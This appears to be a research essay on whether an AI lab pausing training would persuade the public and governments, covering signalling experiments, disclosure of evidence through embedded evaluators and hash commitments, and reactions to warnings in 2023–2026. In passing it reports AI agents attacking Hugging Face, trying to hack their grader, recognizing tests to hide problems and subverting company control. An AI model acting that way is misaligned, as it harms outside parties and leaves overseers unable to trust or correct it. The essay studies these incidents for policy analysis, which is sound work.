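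Volunteers who bought panels might have been keener, or might have lived in towns with better installers. To account for this, the researchers used the fact that some roofs don't get enough sun. A shady roof stops a volunteer from buying panels but shouldn't otherwise affect how well that volunteer persuades the neighbours. Using only the differences in buying that came from roofs, they estimated an even larger effect, about 27 installations per town.

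They then ran three randomized experiments online. In the first, 200 people read an appeal from an ambassador who either had or hadn't installed panels, and rated how likely they were to install some themselves. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.06 when the ambassador had installed panels and 3.97 when the ambassador hadn't. The difference was 0.75 standard deviations, so a random person from the first group would be keener than a random person from the second about 70% of the time. The third experiment, with 1,206 people, tested four more unusual habits, including buying carbon offsets and wearing a mask when ill. The effect was smaller, at 0.33 standard deviations.

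The second experiment, with 399 people, is the most useful for thinking about a lab because it tested why the effect occurs. People also learned that someone had overheard the ambassador in private, either praising solar panels or doubting them. Once they knew this, it mattered much less whether the ambassador had bought any, because people had mainly used the purchase to guess the ambassador's private opinion. A non-buyer who privately believed in panels averaged 4.89, and a buyer who privately doubted them averaged 2.46.

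A lab could gain a lot if the public saw what its leaders say to each other when they don't expect an audience. Internal messages that came out in a lawsuit might persuade people as well as a halt would, and the lab would give up less. But companies know that people trust remarks that seem private. A Macmillan psychology textbook describes how advertisers stage private conversations and pay people to pose as delighted customers in reviews. People would likewise suspect that a convenient leak from a lab was staged.

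Comparing a pause to installing solar panels also makes the pause look better than it should, because most American buyers of panels start saving money after a fairly small number of years, as Kraft-Todd and colleagues point out. Their theory's standard example is someone who eats a wild mushroom to show that it is safe, and an honest person loses nothing by doing this. A lab that pauses loses a lot even if it is right about the danger, and benefits only if others respond.

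| Experiments | What the speaker did | Speech or payment | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walster, Aronson and Abrahams | Argued for stronger law enforcement as a criminal | Speech | Opinions on law enforcement |
| Eagly, Wood and Chaiken | Took a position listeners hadn't expected | Speech | Opinions on the topic |
| Combs and Keller | Praised a political opponent | Speech | Trust and willingness to vote |
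| Benegal and Scruggs | Defended climate science as a Republican | Speech | Acceptance of the science |
| Attari and colleagues | Saved energy at home | Small cost, partly recovered in lower bills | Credibility, and policy support slightly |
| Kraft-Todd and colleagues | Bought solar panels | Upfront cost, usually recovered later | Purchases, and intentions to buy |

Only Attari and colleagues tested whether a speaker's conduct changes support for a law, which is the effect that a pausing lab needs.

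### Tests of warnings about AI

Researchers have tested many messages about AI, but they have usually varied what the warning says rather than who gives it. Political scientists at the University of Zurich showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits, and found that the headlines about catastrophe didn't distract people from present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. So even if people believed a lab that paused because it feared losing control of AI, its warning would be the kind that did worst in that study.

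In an online experiment about AI's effects on the environment, it made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. Neither had an obvious stake, so the result is little evidence of how people respond to warnings from company executives.

The nearest thing to a test of whether people believe AI executives' warnings comes from the research firm Engagious, which held focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each message as they heard it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

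By the second round, more had come out about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack, and people of both persuasions became noticeably more worried. Most hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified.

These were focus groups, and nobody assigned people to the two scripts at random. The second script also admitted that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that it is dehumanizing, so we can't attribute the result to the attack alone. Still, the result fits the earlier point that an accident is better evidence of danger than a company's worry. Party alone doesn't explain conservatives' doubts, since Musk, one of the three executives, had spent heavily to elect Trump.

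Participants in the first round supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A lab may not need to convince people that AI could kill them to get rules on testing. It probably would need to convince them to get a law that stops its rivals from training more capable models, which goes much further than any of the six policies.

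A better experiment would be easy to run. Each participant would read about a lab that warns of danger and keeps training, a lab that warns and halts, independent scientists who give the same warning, or no warning at all. Researchers would then ask how dangerous AI is, whether the law should bind every lab, and whether the lab seems sincere. Attari and colleagues had about 300 people per version, enough for roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points, and paid each of them $1.50. With the same sample size and pay, the four versions would cost $1,800 in payments. A lab considering giving up billions of dollars could afford that, as well as a much larger sample to see whether conservatives react differently.

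### Why a lab is a harder case

The criminal in the 1966 experiment had an obvious interest, but people disagree about what an AI company gains from frightening them. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in 1953 and decided to ask for more research into whether smoking was harmful. It argues that the cigarette makers responded to the threat of regulation by creating doubt, while AI companies respond to it by filling the debate with possible future risks. A reader who accepts this argument learns nothing from a lab's warning.

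A halt should persuade a reader who doubts a lab's warnings more than another warning would, because the lab would no longer have to explain why it is still building the technology it warns about. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares AI researchers who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to a head of safety at Boeing who announces before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Most passengers would want to know why Boeing was still building those aircraft.

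How the lab reaches its decision may also affect how much people trust it. In experiments with anonymous strangers online, which the researchers described in The New Republic, people put more trust in someone who did a good deed without first weighing the pros and cons. People who calculate first seem likely to betray others when they have enough to gain. A lab that publishes a long analysis of what it would lose, or promises to halt only if several conditions hold, might therefore look less principled than one that just stops. Governments will want to see the analysis anyway, so the lab may be unable to satisfy both them and the public.

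Public trust could also backfire. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less likely to support regulation or a slowdown. This is only a correlation, but a lab that won the public's trust by pausing might lead people to think the industry could regulate itself. The lab would have to say clearly that it doesn't trust its competitors, or itself, to develop AI safely without laws. Independent researchers might be better placed to deliver that message, since they were among the sources people trusted for guidance on AI safety in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025).

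Participants in these experiments read a clear paragraph with no one disputing it. Most people would hear about a real pause from a politician or news outlet that had already decided what it meant. One audience might hear that a company had given up billions of dollars to warn the public, and another that it was virtue-signalling while China caught up. Some of the conservative men in the Engagious groups raised China without prompting from a lab's critics, worrying that American rules would not restrain it. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so this concern need not turn them against a pause, but a lab that paused without addressing it would probably lose their support.

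Officials have less need to guess what a lab believes from how it behaves, because their staff can read its test results. They also have to think about budgets, the military and their own party. Attari and colleagues, who wanted their findings to help climate policy, warned that legislators respond far more to organized activists than to public opinion. If they are right, a pause would influence Congress mainly by giving campaigners something to organize around, and a small average shift in survey respondents' views would achieve little by itself.

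An official who believes the lab's warning may still decide not to act on it, because acting can go against the official's interests too. In 2010 Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his primary after calling for action on climate change. The Monkey Cage cites his defeat as an example of why Republicans who take such a stand are persuasive, but it also helps explain why so few do.

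## What evidence a pausing lab can publish safely

When a lab stops training, people will ask what it found. In Ruby's fictional news report, Anthropic says only that its safety techniques are "not yet adequate for models at this capability level", and anonymous insiders give reporters two different explanations. One reader objected that a pause announced this way has already failed, because if journalists are still asking why the lab stopped, it has given rivals and governments no reason to change course. In this reader's view, a pause makes the world safer only by convincing others that there is something to fear, so the lab needs conclusive evidence of danger.

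OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The directors may have had good reasons, but employees and investors had only their word for it. A lab that asked Congress to halt its competitors without explaining why would be in much the same position, though it would at least be giving up its own revenue.

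Ruby replied that the story was about how the world would react to a pause, not about how Anthropic would carry one out. Thomas Kwa answered that nobody can predict the reaction without knowing what evidence the lab offers. The invented figures used earlier support Kwa, since a costly pause raised the audience's estimate of the danger only from 20% to about 30%. Suppose outside experts confirm a failed safety test, and such a failure is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. That finding alone would raise the estimate from 20% to 50%. The pause might raise it further, but not if the lab stopped only because of that test, since that would count the same evidence twice.

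### Kwa's alternative, step by step

In the pause scenario that Kwa found more plausible, a lab is two months ahead of its competitors. It has relied on three arguments for its models' safety: they can't do serious harm, they aren't inclined to, and the lab's monitoring would catch them if they tried. The lab finds that at least two of these arguments no longer hold for its newest model.

The lab tries easy fixes first, such as extra monitoring, and then repeats parts of the training. The results are inconclusive, because the model may recognize the tests and hide the problem. After three weeks, 40% of the company is working on the problem. When the lab has a month of its lead left, the chief executive decides to pause indefinitely.

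Private contacts then reveal similar problems at rival labs, and METR and Britain's AI Security Institute review the evidence. The lab briefs the other developers at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and argues that no technique it knows of can fix the problem or even measure it. The chief executive takes a draft policy to Congress only after these steps, and makes the case at the United Nations a week later.

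Kwa guesses that the crisis would cost the lab $2 billion of its valuation a day, or about $42 billion over the three weeks of failed repairs. Those repairs are part of the evidence, because if a lab stops at the first bad result, its competitors can say they would have fixed the problem. The order of the briefings also helps. By the time politicians hear the claim, people outside the lab have checked it, and the competitors can't honestly say they have never seen anything similar.

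The plan requires a danger that is clear enough to demonstrate but small enough to contain. Anthropic's tests of biological risk could neither establish the risk nor rule it out, which suggests that a lab might have to decide on less clear evidence. Kwa's scenario suggests that a lab that can't prove its model is dangerous may still be able to prove that its methods for showing the model is safe have stopped working, which outsiders can check.

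### Sorting the evidence by risk

Some of the most convincing evidence would be dangerous to publish. In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The hazard may come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a virus, from a general idea without details, or from pointing out which of many known ideas is worth pursuing.

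A pause announcement can easily create a hazard by revealing to rivals that a method works. If a lab says it stopped because a new training method made its model far more capable than expected, rivals may adopt that method sooner than if the lab had said nothing.

One way to divide the evidence is by what an outsider could do with it.

| Evidence | For the public | For evaluators | For governments only |
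|---|---|---|---|
| Measured misbehavior | What the model did, how often, and which safeguards missed it | Full records and access to the model | Weaknesses in victims' systems that nobody has repaired |
| Failed safety tests | The standard the lab set in advance, and the result | The test questions and the model's answers | Gaps in the safeguards of models already on sale |
| Dangerous abilities | That independent experts confirmed the ability, and roughly how serious it is | Results, for evaluators with the right expertise and security | The specific weapon or flaw |
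| Methods that rivals could copy | The overall effect, such as how much faster progress has become | The training details needed to check that claim | Enough detail to write a rule that covers the method |

Evidence of misbehavior is the safest to publish, because knowing that a model deceived its testers doesn't help anyone build a weapon or a better model. Methods are the most awkward to publish, because skeptics need the same details that competitors want.

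### Incident reports

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents produced the closest thing to conclusive evidence so far. On August 26, METR published an independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Amodei cited it in September when he wrote that the agents had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. A published account of misbehavior therefore helped persuade the head of a competing lab to call for a slowdown, though not to stop.

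People can still disagree about what such an incident means. Amodei interpreted the behavior as fanatical devotion, while Redwood Research thought the agents were chasing a high score. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents, which helped because a pattern is harder to dismiss than a single event.

Incident reports have two drawbacks as justification for a pause. The lab usually chooses which incidents to disclose, and a lab that stops before anything goes wrong has none to report. External tests of finished models won't solve these problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, adds that a model may recognize a test, and that much of the risk depends on how a company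 monitors its models internally. Outside evaluators can assess that monitoring only if they work inside the company.

### What evaluators inside a lab can publish

Embedded evaluators are a compromise between publishing everything and asking people to trust the lab. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish some safety information because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It instead shows this information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions with as much of the evidence as they can.

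In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal AI tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company can't veto their reports. But it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

METR's report the following month was a good test of the compromise. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or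 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to reveal that it had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

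A paused lab would have less commercial reason to redact the evidence it publishes, because it would no longer be competing to build the best model. But it would have a stronger safety reason, because any detail that helped its rivals go faster would partly defeat the purpose of the pause.

Evaluators can also tell the public when a lab's private view differs from its published one. In August Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),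 METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR would have had much less basis for that finding without access to the private version.

Redaction isn't always this heavy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot in February and March that assessed the risk of AI agents inside the companies acting against them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Companies seem to redact less evidence about misbehavior than about how they make their models, which fits the table above.

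OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's offer, and announced its own program on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organizations, each with a limited task:

- Apollo will spend four months, with a team of six, investigating whether models try to subvert the company's control over them.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
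- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

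Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but concluded that the program gives them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the program much more restrictive than promised. OpenAI copied the promise quickly but delivered less, so the episode is weaker evidence for the race to the top than it first seemed.

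Evaluators who were already working with a lab when a problem arose could watch its attempted fixes fail and report that without revealing the methods. If the lab invited them only after deciding to pause, they would have to reconstruct events from the lab's own records.

### Two discoveries about encryption

Anthropic recently disclosed one discovery about encryption in full and, with OpenAI, withheld the details of another. On November 16, Anthropic gave several cryptographers mathematical results on lattice cryptography, a leading way to protect data against future quantum computers. Two weeks later, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its verdict, and Anthropic released the results.

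The most prominent result was a new quantum attack on some lattice systems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calculates that using it against the current US standards would take far more than 2^1000 operations. Previously known attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are far beyond practical reach. CIRG's experts expected the new attack to improve, but advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards. Because they had seen the whole method in advance, they could tell the public how serious the attack was the same day it was announced.

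CIRG also asked AI labs to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. A pausing lab should do the same with its safety tests, because a single alarming result means little until people know how many tests the lab ran. If a safe model has a 1% chance of failing any one test by bad luck, a lab that runs 100 independent tests has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure.

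The other discovery affects encryption in use today. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in it while testing unreleased models, and reported them to the US government. On December 2 the NSA and two other federal offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some current cryptography, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". They gave no details. The NSA also urged organizations to upgrade their encryption faster.

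This came two days after the lattice results and caused confusion. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quoted experts who said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still upgrade quickly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. On December 5 the two labs confirmed the weaknesses in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), explaining that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new standards. The labs still withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

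Officials were evidently willing to act on evidence that the public hadn't seen. But President Trump had already ordered a faster move to new encryption in June, so the discoveries pushed the government further in a direction it had chosen. A request to halt AI training would not have that advantage. The labs had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, but it still took three days to publish an explanation that separated the two discoveries. To help avoid similar confusion, a lab planning a pause should agree on its explanation before anyone makes an announcement.

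### Proving what the lab knew, and when

A lab that must keep its evidence secret can still prove that it had the evidence when it paused. It can use a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 beginning 185f8db3. Nobody can practically reconstruct a long file from its hash, or find a different file with the same hash.

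The lab would publish the hash of its evidence on the day it paused. Once the danger had passed, it would release the file, and anyone could compute the file's hash and check that it matched the published one. A match would show that the lab had written the file before the pause and hadn't changed it since. Security researchers have long used hashes this way to prove that they knew of a software flaw before the manufacturer fixed it.

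If the file is short, someone could guess its contents, hash each guess and compare the results with the published hash. The lab can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and keeping the string secret until the file is released.

Publishing a hash would help a lab answer the charge that its pause is cover for something else, because the lab couldn't invent a reason afterwards. Officials and evaluators could also use the hash to confirm that they had all seen the same file. But it proves only that the file existed when the hash was published, not that its contents are true. A dishonest lab could publish hashes of ten conflicting predictions and later reveal only the one that came true, so an honest lab should state how many hashes it has published and promise to reveal every prediction.

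On the day of the pause, the public would see only the hash, a meaningless string. It works as a signal because the lab would be embarrassed later if the file didn't support its claims. This ties the lab's hands, in the sense used earlier, only if the lab will eventually have to open the file. The lab could give a copy to a court or an evaluator, with a release date, so that it couldn't quietly keep the file closed. The December statement from Anthropic and OpenAI contains no hash. Publishing one would have set a latest possible date for each discovery, and the labs may have considered even that too revealing.

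### Evaluators who depend on the lab

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors have influence only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has only as much authority over Anthropic as Anthropic chooses to allow.

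METR's record offers some evidence that it doesn't just try to please Anthropic. It took no payment from the company for its autumn assessment, although it did accept free use of the company's models. It has also publicly criticized Anthropic's February risk report. After reviewing part of the report, METR (2026) concluded that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

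Gyges's other two points are harder to answer. The autumn team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people working for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's time. In an earlier review, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them. Anthropic can still end the arrangement, though it would have to explain why.

People normally worry that an evaluator who depends on a lab will call its models safe. A lab that had paused would want the evaluator to confirm the danger, so critics would suspect the evaluator of exaggerating. Suppose an evaluator reports serious danger 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't. An audience that sees a 20% chance of serious danger and fully trusts the evaluator should raise its estimate to 50% after such a report. If the audience thinks there is an even chance that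 the evaluator would report danger whatever it found, it should raise its estimate only to about 27%.

An evaluator's earlier findings can make its warning more credible. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, so it doesn't raise the alarm every time. Government testers would be more credible still, because they don't need the lab's money or goodwill. The most convincing confirmation would come from a competitor's models. METR has agreed to work inside OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and if it found the same failure at both, OpenAI would have a strong reason to look for a mistake in the finding.

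## What costly warnings about AI have done to opinion and policy

No frontier lab has yet stopped training as a warning, so nobody can measure the effect of a full halt. But people in the AI industry have issued several prominent warnings since 2023, some at greater personal sacrifice than others. Some warnings led only to statements, and others led to a voluntary agreement or to binding restrictions, the only outcome of the three that can stop a rival that wants to continue.

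| Warning | Cost to the people who gave it | Main reaction | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Almost nothing | Statements | ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just come out |
| Hinton leaves Google, May 2023 | A senior job, late in his career | Statements | The same |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, April 2026 | About two months of sales | Government restrictions on new models | What the models could do |
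| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Very little | A senator's demand for a pause | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Very little at first | Endorsements by rivals, then a voluntary accord | More incidents, and elections in November |

### The warnings of 2023

Signing the open letter of March 2023, which asked labs to pause for six months, required almost no sacrifice. Geoffrey Hinton gave up more when he left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. His research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, so he was also casting doubt on his own life's work, which should have made him more persuasive. But he was 75, so leaving his job was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been at 45.

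Americans became more worried about AI in 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked them since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% at the start of August 2023, by far the largest change in the series. However, ChatGPT had been out for only two weeks when the December survey was done, so many people first tried this kind of AI during the same months. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found a sudden rise in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, and mentioned both ChatGPT and a statement by experts about extinction.

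Fear of extinction from AI seems able to fade after a costly warning like Hinton's departure, and to grow without one. On April 3, 2023, twelve days after the open letter, 46% of 20,810 American adults told YouGov (2023) they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In YouGov's survey of 1,989 adults that November, the figure was 43%. By late 2024 it was down to 36% of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) then reported a rise from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, with no departure like Hinton's to explain it.

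### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on April 7, 2026. The model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and gave selected defenders access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

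This was a partial pause at the release stage, since Anthropic could still use Mythos internally and train a successor. By June 12, when the Commerce Department intervened, Anthropic was already supplying customers with Mythos 5.

If Anthropic's sales were running at $30 billion a year that spring, and a general release would have raised them by a tenth, waiting two months cost about $500 million. These figures are invented, but that loss is only an eighth of the $4 billion that a pretender would pay to be believed in the earlier example. Anthropic also gained from waiting, because the announcement advertised what its models could do, and government agencies soon wanted to use Mythos. Even a lab that didn't fear AI might have held back a hacking tool to avoid lawsuits.

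The US government reacted more strongly to Mythos than to any other warning of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes two months in which the Trump administration restricted some frontier models and selectively released others, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for several weeks. OpenAI then had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials judged its abilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

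A rule that began with one lab did spread to its main rival, as supporters of a pause hope would happen. But officials were probably responding to what the models could do rather than to Anthropic's sacrifice. The government restricted GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI hadn't held it back voluntarily. It also ordered Anthropic to limit access only after the company had started selling a successor to Mythos, not while it was withholding Mythos itself. Neither company had to stop training.

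Such restrictions are also a poor basis for a lab's decision to pause. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to share its framework for reviewing frontier models, so that Congress could use it when writing rules. A paused lab could hardly rely on an unpublished framework to restrain its competitors.

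### The employees' letter

The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its signatories wanted Washington to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI, but they didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes the commentator Daniel Eth, who compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car.

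Signing was fairly safe, since several of the labs' own leaders signed too and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter is therefore weak evidence of sacrifice, but it shows that concern was widespread among people who saw the labs' work from the inside. Some of them were far more worried than the text suggests. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, though he said the figure was approximate and changed from day to day. A statement that more than 1,200 employees of competing companies can all sign tends to leave out such views.

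The employees' letter reached politicians. The day after it appeared, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, Axios reported. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, demanding that they pause. He cited the letter as a call for a "pause button", although it had asked for less than that. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face and the first use of AI to create new viruses, so he might well have written even without the employees' letter.

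Sanders quoted the three companies' promises to stop in certain circumstances, including Anthropic's from 2023, and threatened action in the Senate if they didn't keep them. This is some evidence that a public pledge can constrain a lab, since Sanders was still using Anthropic's pledge against it six months after the company had dropped it. The only penalty so far was an angry letter, though by September Sanders was also pushing for a law to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI.

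### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, September 12. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk agreed about an hour later and Altman at 12:30. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", adding that the details needed working through. Musk's support was the most surprising because, although he had signed the 2023 open letter, he had stayed out of the industry's more recent joint calls for a slowdown.

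All three mentioned Amodei or his essay by name, so the essay almost certainly prompted them to speak. No other warning has such a clear effect. But a post on X requires very little sacrifice, and Amodei asked for less than a halt, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic committed to taking only one of his three steps unilaterally, which was letting in evaluators.

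Some of the news that weekend did not stem from Amodei's essay. On Friday, the day before the essay appeared, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That could have been a larger sacrifice than anything in the essay, but it may not have been much of one, because by the end of the month OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Members of Congress had also begun pressing House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and do something about AI.

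Berkowitz suggested that the endorsements were self-interested. Elections were 51 days away and lawmakers were finding that a crackdown on the industry could win votes, so supporting safety in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, the rivals were responding to Congress as much as to Amodei.

Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Sacks did not want American AI to slow down, and he might not have changed his mind if a lab had accepted the challenge. Still, he had publicly said that a unilateral slowdown would count as evidence of sincerity, and a lab that stopped could remind him of that.

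### The White House accord

On September 29, seventeen days after the essay, leaders of six companies went to the White House and signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The text fits on one page, with the signatures on another. It says that companies developing frontier models should have four layers of control:

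1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

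The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models or requires it to stop if an audit goes badly.

The accord creates no legal duties. Its drafters said it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord constrains the companies only weakly because it sets no penalty for ignoring it, though a company that did so would be breaking a public promise to the president, who could punish it in other ways.

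The accord's wording gives some clues about what led to it. The clause on unintended hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents, so the incidents probably influenced it more than any warning did. The provision for outside evaluators resembles the first step Amodei proposed, though the accord doesn't require them to work inside the company. It doesn't include his main request, which was for limits on the pace of progress.

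An accord like this could make binding rules less likely. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", but Sacks treated the problem as solved, announcing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If officials can answer public alarm with a voluntary pact, a pause might frighten people and create demand for rules, yet leave rivals free to train whatever they like.

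### Opinion before and after

Polls can show whether the public changed its mind over this period only if the same pollster repeats the same question. Four such questions are useful here.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result | Warnings in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited? (Pew) | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 | Mythos and Anthropic's June essay |
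| Will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? (Quinnipiac) | About the same, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | Every warning of 2026 up to Amodei's essay |
| Does AI do more harm than good? (Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 | Uncertain |
| Will AI reduce the number of jobs? (Quinnipiac) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 | None of those in 2026 |

Pew's latest survey polled 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28. General concern was two points higher than the year before, a rise small enough to be chance, so Mythos and the June essay had no visible effect on it. More events fell between Quinnipiac's two polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, describes the result as little changed from March 30. In those six months Anthropic withheld Mythos, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 lab employees signed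 their letter, and the heads of the leading labs called for a slower pace.

The question was about people's daily lives, though, and someone can think AI might kill everyone while finding it useful at work. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from September 18 to 21, instead reports growing concern. In that poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Quinnipiac also found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. That figure is high, but it can't show a change without an earlier result for the same question.

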